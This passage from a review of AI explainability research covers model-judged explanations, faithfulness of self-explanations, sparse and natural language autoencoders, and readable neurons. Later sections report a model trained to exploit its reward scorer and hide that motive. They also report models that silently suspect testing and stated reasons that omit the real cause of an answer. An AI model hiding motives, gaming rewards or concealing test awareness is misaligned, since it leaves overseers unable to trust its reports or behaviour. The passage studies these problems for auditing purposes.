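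Researchers can block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", but Poché and colleagues found that this creates another. The best-scoring "explanation" then only linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon", which revealed what the label stood for but not how the classifier recognises surgeons.

The judges in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Stronger judges might make better use of explanations, but they might also be better at solving the task without them. Poché and colleagues conclude that high scores are not evidence that the judges used the explanations, which leaves open whether they did. A study that uses models instead of people as judges therefore needs a comparison group that sees no explanation, and tasks that the judges cannot already solve on their own.

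Kenny and colleagues tested whether models rank kinds of explanation in the same order as people do. They adapted five human studies for 14 models. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

One of the five was the SafeLimit experiment on drinking and driving. Models have probably already learned the Widmark formula, so the researchers replaced it with an invented rule and unnamed features. For eight of the 14 models, counterfactual explanations ranked first, causal ones second and no explanation last, as in the human averages. Random rankings would produce this order about one time in six. But the causal group's place in the human order is uncertain.

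Models and people agreed less when the differences in the human results were small. On a task of classifying biographies, the models were already so accurate that explanations could help them only a little. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to shortlist explanations before testing them on people. Even a perfect ranking would not show how much the best explanation helps people. None of the five studies tested self-explanations.

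### Attributions put into words

Despite those limits, model judges can be useful for comparing explanation formats. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The attribution method altered parts of the input to find the sentences or words that most influenced each answer. A judge, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

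| What the judge saw | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8 to 9 |
| A reason written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | about 2 |
| The most influential words alone | −1 to 1 |

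(Each range covers the three models.)

Rewriting the attributions as fluent prose did not help. The rewritten versions drew on the same evidence as the templates, but condensing it into one sentence may have lost detail that the judge needed.

Chain-of-thought reasoning did best, but much of its benefit had little to do with the model that produced it. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24 points in predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points in predicting the other models' answers. Reasoning about a passage can help the judge find the answer to a second question about it, whichever model is answering. In the January study, where the judges had no shared passage to work from, chain-of-thought reasoning had no advantage over reasons written after the answer.

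Another approach uses attributions to shape what the model writes. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) presents two such methods. One trains a model to use highlighted parts of the input when it explains its answer. The other steers a fact-checking model towards pairs of passages that agree or conflict, so that it can explain why it is uncertain.

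Sun reports that both methods make explanations more faithful. One test inserts a word into the input, and if the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. People also generally found the new explanations more helpful and less repetitive. These results cover faithfulness and people's opinions, so it is still unknown whether combining the methods helps anyone predict the model's behavior. In a separate fact-checking study in the thesis, participants generally considered the evidence itself the most reliable way to check the model's verdict.

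### When the stated reason leaves out the cause

A self-explanation can be useful on average and still omit what decided a particular answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied both possibilities in 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models made yes/no judgements about descriptions such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's job. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, usually with one or two details changed. They did this with and without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer.

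Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. To compare models that were easier or harder to predict, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, explanations remove 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Every predictor also made predictions without explanations, so knowledge of the task alone cannot account for the improvement. However, no people took part, and the January study is a reason not to assume that they would benefit as much.

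In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the principle still implied going straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again killing the men. Models sometimes change their answers at random, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

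Despite such cases, the models did not generally seem to hide socially sensitive reasons. When they predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common after a change in education or occupation, but not after a change in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the relevant features. Their tests gave the models no obvious incentive to conceal anything, so the results may not apply where models have one.

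Researchers more often look for omissions by planting a cue, such as a hint that the user favours one answer. If the cue changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. Mayne and colleagues point out that such cues change newer models' answers less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. They quote the 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

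Sun discusses a 2026 argument by Zaman and Srivastava that written reasoning that leaves out a cue may be incomplete, rather than false, because the model had limited room to write. The distinction matters for judging the model, but an auditor who needed to know about the cue would miss it either way. Sun also trained models to score better on one measure of faithful reasoning and found that their scores on other measures did not consistently improve. A claim that a model's reasoning is faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

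Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have self-knowledge that an outsider could not supply. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 36% to 32%. This is evidence that models have some self-knowledge, but around nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model supplied the explanation.

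### Tutors' know-how, described by a language model

People also struggle to explain their own decisions. Some participants, for example, could predict the curve classifier but not describe its rule. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could describe expert maths tutors' know-how from their behaviour.

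Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to pupils' mistakes and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and had it write down the experts' thinking process. The 456 participants in the final sample had no experience of tutoring maths. Each received one of four guides or none, and replied to five pupils' mistakes.

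GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap below is the experts' average score minus the novices':

| Guide | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

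Novices with the last guide scored about as well as the experts, and significantly better than novices with the experts' own guide. This advantage disappeared when GPT-4o had to fit what it found into three steps, so the guide's format clearly mattered as well as the conversations.

The successful guide's advantage over the experts' guide was mainly in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. The second of its eight steps was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies written with it opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". In the experts' guide, encouraging the pupil was one of ten strategies, so a novice could easily skip it.

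That advice is fairly common knowledge. In a related test where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general teaching tips from two universities' websites worked about as well overall as the guide drawn from the conversations. The guide did produce more useful replies, which suggests that GPT-4o had learned something specific to maths tutoring. GPT-4o's scores might be biased towards advice it wrote, but they agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors (a rank correlation of 0.71), and the main results held when a model from another company did the scoring.

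Cho and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the model uncovered knowledge the experts could not express. The results show that the model's guide was better advice, but not that it described how the experts decide. When GPT-4o followed the guide, its replies scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own, whereas a faithful account of the experts' rule should lead to replies like theirs, including their weaknesses. A more direct test would ask people to use each guide to predict which of several replies an expert had written.

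GPT-4o had some advantages over the experts it described, since it could compare hundreds of decisions with what novices had done in the same situations and did not rely on anyone's introspection. The outside models in Mayne and colleagues' test explained only a single case, and the model's own explanation was slightly better. An outside observer is therefore most likely to give the better account when it can see many varied decisions. None of these studies gave an outside observer several hundred of a language model's answers and compared its account with the model's own on new questions. In the self-driving car example, someone who saw both of GPT-5.2's choices would have had good reason to suspect that gender mattered, while the reason the model gave for its first choice suggested a different factor.

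## Describing a language model's internal states in words

A language model's explanation of its own answer is more output, and it can leave out what decided the answer. Researchers can instead try to translate the numbers inside the network into words. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A concept vector such as TCAV's can test activations only for a concept that somebody has already thought of, but sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders don't need a list of concepts.

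### Splitting an activation into features

Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this. It converts an activation *h* into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each number *zᵢ* is the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction *dᵢ* in the layer. (A feature here is a unit of the network's internal activity, not a part of the input such as income.) Training minimises

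‖h − (b + Σ zᵢdᵢ)‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where *b* is a constant. The squared term measures what the reconstruction misses, and the λ term discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once.

Imagine a layer with two neurons and three features: sport (1, 0), money (0, 1) and player transfers (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3 × sport + 4 × money and 5 × player transfers. The autoencoder's penalty is 7λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so describing the activation as "player transfers" gives a lower loss.

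The formula does not reward directions for being understandable to people. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats good reconstruction and meaningful features as separate achievements that need separate tests.

### A label that fits the top examples

The features also come without names. To label one, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. To score the label, they check how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active in new passages. An autoencoder can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* automates both steps.

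Suppose a feature in a news classifier is most active on football and basketball results, and gets the label "sports results":

| Passage | What the label implies | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|
| "Arsenal won 3–1" | Active | Active |
| "The Lakers won 98–91" | Active | Active |
| "The bakery opens at seven" | Inactive | Inactive |
| "The Senate voted 52–48" | Inactive | Active |
| "Arsenal won by three goals to one" | Active | Inactive |

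The label is right about the first three passages and wrong about the last two. Randomly chosen text contains few near misses like these, so the label would score almost perfectly on a test that mixed top examples with random passages. "Two numbers joined by a dash" fits all five, though "open 9–5" might show that this label is too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label supported only by top examples as weak evidence, and give the most weight to tests with near misses. Labels in use often fall short of this standard. For *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) had to filter the labels in Neuronpedia, a public collection, before training a model on them, because the labels varied so much in reliability.

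Even a label that passes a test on near misses describes only when the feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026) make this objection in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* and look at which words a feature makes the model more likely to produce. In two versions of the Gemma 2 model, about a quarter of features pointed clearly to a group of related words. That share depends on cutoffs they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how many features are meaningful. They also switched off some of these features in two models, on the text where each was most active. In 88–100% of cases, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the associated word more than switching off a comparable feature did.

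### Detecting, steering and deciding

Someone who learns that the news classifier has a feature for scores might draw three different conclusions from it:

- The feature detects scores, so it is active when a text contains one.
- The feature can steer the output, so raising it makes the classifier answer "Sports".
- The classifier used the feature to decide about this particular article.

Only the last is about the decision rule. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that evidence for detection or steering does not establish it. Detection is not enough because a network can represent something without using it.

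Steering can also mislead in a less obvious way, which the survey illustrates with a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. In a simple version, one neuron is +1 for positive film reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. Another is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Activity is therefore (1, 0) for a positive review and (−1, 0) for a negative one. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1) by raising the negative review's component along it to match the positive review's. This adds (1, 1) to the negative review's activity, which becomes (0, 1). The second neuron is now active, so the output changes. The direction correlates with sentiment, and steering along it changes the answer, but the model never used it to judge a review.

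Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use part of its network. If two parts do the same job, switching off either one may change nothing, even though the model uses both. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore want researchers to change the meaning of the text as well as the activation, and to check for other routes through the network.

### Thirty minutes with a news classifier

For *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) watched people work with such features. Their tool, SAEfarer, displays the features of a classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which eight are active for each token. A user can rank the features by how often the classifier makes a certain prediction or mistake on articles that activate them, read short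 excerpts, and type in text to see whether it activates a feature.

Five PhD students who research interpretability or explainability each joined a two-hour video call. After a tutorial and some practice, they explored the classifier for 30 minutes and found the rankings helpful for locating features connected with predictions and errors. Some features with high error rates contained articles that a model could reasonably confuse, but the excerpts were too short to tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong.

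Some excerpts were also too short to work out what a feature represented. A feature's activity can depend on words outside the excerpt, so pasting the excerpt into the test box might give a different result. Some features had no clear meaning, and one participant thought the tool would "be limited by the quality of the SAEs".

Most participants wanted a single view of all the features active in an article, which SAEfarer did not offer. Without that, a user can learn that a feature often accompanies the answer "Sports", but not how the classifier weighs it against the other active features. The sessions were a pilot test of the tool's usability, and nobody measured whether the students could predict the classifier's answers afterwards. The students were specialists, so other users would probably have more trouble.

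### Translating an activation into a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone.

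The two copies train together to minimise the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation and E stands for the average over many activations. If always guessing *h̄* gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the score is 0.7.

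An untrained copy produces nonsense when it receives an activation, so training started with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read fragments of text and described what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbaliser then generated different descriptions and got a reward when the reconstruction was close to the original activation. A penalty kept its writing from drifting too far from the original style. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

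In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the next one, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then completed the rhyme as the researchers intended about half the time, though some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

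An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples where someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

### False details and hidden motives

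The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking anything important by another method.

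The researchers also tested whether the descriptions could help an AI auditor find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores answers during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors without access to the training data found this motive 12–15% of the time when they had the descriptions. Without the descriptions, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

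This is an improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The descriptions mainly helped it connect habits to their common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits it found. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them.

Anthropic also uses the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the whole response if at least one description suggested awareness. The 26% is therefore useful for comparing situations, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

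### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In its hypothetical example, a description links an activation to apologetic words, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The apologetic words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the reconstruction score.

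For a simpler case, suppose a layer has only two states, one before the model apologises and one before it jokes, and the verbaliser calls them "apology" and "joke". If we swap the two words in both the verbaliser and the reconstructor, the reconstructions stay as accurate as before, but the descriptions are all false. The reconstruction score cannot distinguish true descriptions from false ones, because it measures only whether the verbaliser and reconstructor use the same code.

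The initial examples and the style penalty largely keep the words close to their usual meaning. In early experiments without the examples, some descriptions became garbled while their scores rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor was not relying on peculiar wording or order. These tests would not catch the swapped words, though, because the French for "joke" would still lead to the apology state. A complete swap is unlikely in a system that starts from English summaries. A description that gives a true theme but invents the reason for it is much more plausible, and translation would not catch that either.

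In another test, Šekrst and Geld removed individual statements from the descriptions. Removing true statements harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false statements related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false ones. They take the second result as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right state, whether or not a statement is true. All the statements in this test were about the text the model had read, not about what the state did.

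The rhyme experiment is better evidence, because it changed the model's output. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They add that such an experiment may not show what kind of state it is. In another experiment, the model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. The state clearly affected the choice, but it might be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers.

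The same doubt applies to test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs of it when they made the test questions more realistic, as expected if the descriptions reflect a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that the signs would also become rarer if the underlying state registered only artificial wording or benchmark formatting. One description counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which could mean only that the model recognised a familiar kind of question.

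Šekrst and Geld think independent checks are missing where auditors need them most, because nobody can observe a model's belief that it is being tested, and a real model with a hidden goal doesn't come with a record of that goal. That is somewhat too pessimistic, since their own proposal would provide a partial check. They suggest editing the part of a description that explains the state, then running the edited description through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is not evidence for that part. If it does change, researchers can apply the difference between the two reconstructions to the model and see whether it behaves as the explanation implies. They also want each description to separate what identifies the state from what explains it, and want stronger checks where a mistake would do more harm.

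Even if an edit succeeded, it might have opened a route the model does not normally use, as with the idle neuron. A description can also correctly mention an influence without revealing whether it mattered, as jaisood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* also reports. To find out, a person has to remove the influence from the prompt and run the model again.

### Reading single neurons

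Both kinds of autoencoder place another trained model between the reader and the network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this is mostly unnecessary. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

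For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Research at Anthropic is consistent with this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. These seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" to the output. Its automatic label, based on when it was active, did not mention John.

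If this holds up, a person could read a label for a part of the network itself, without wondering whether an autoencoder had distorted it. They would still need to test the label on near misses and find out whether the neuron affected a given decision. In their second part, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

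*Media Monitor* also mentions two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with readable neurons, since neurons can be readable even if nobody has interpreted them yet.

The number of descriptions a person would have to read may be the bigger obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. The model studied in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) needed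 320 neurons in each layer for every token. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of scene classifiers, most participants wanted an explanation with no more than 32 concepts.
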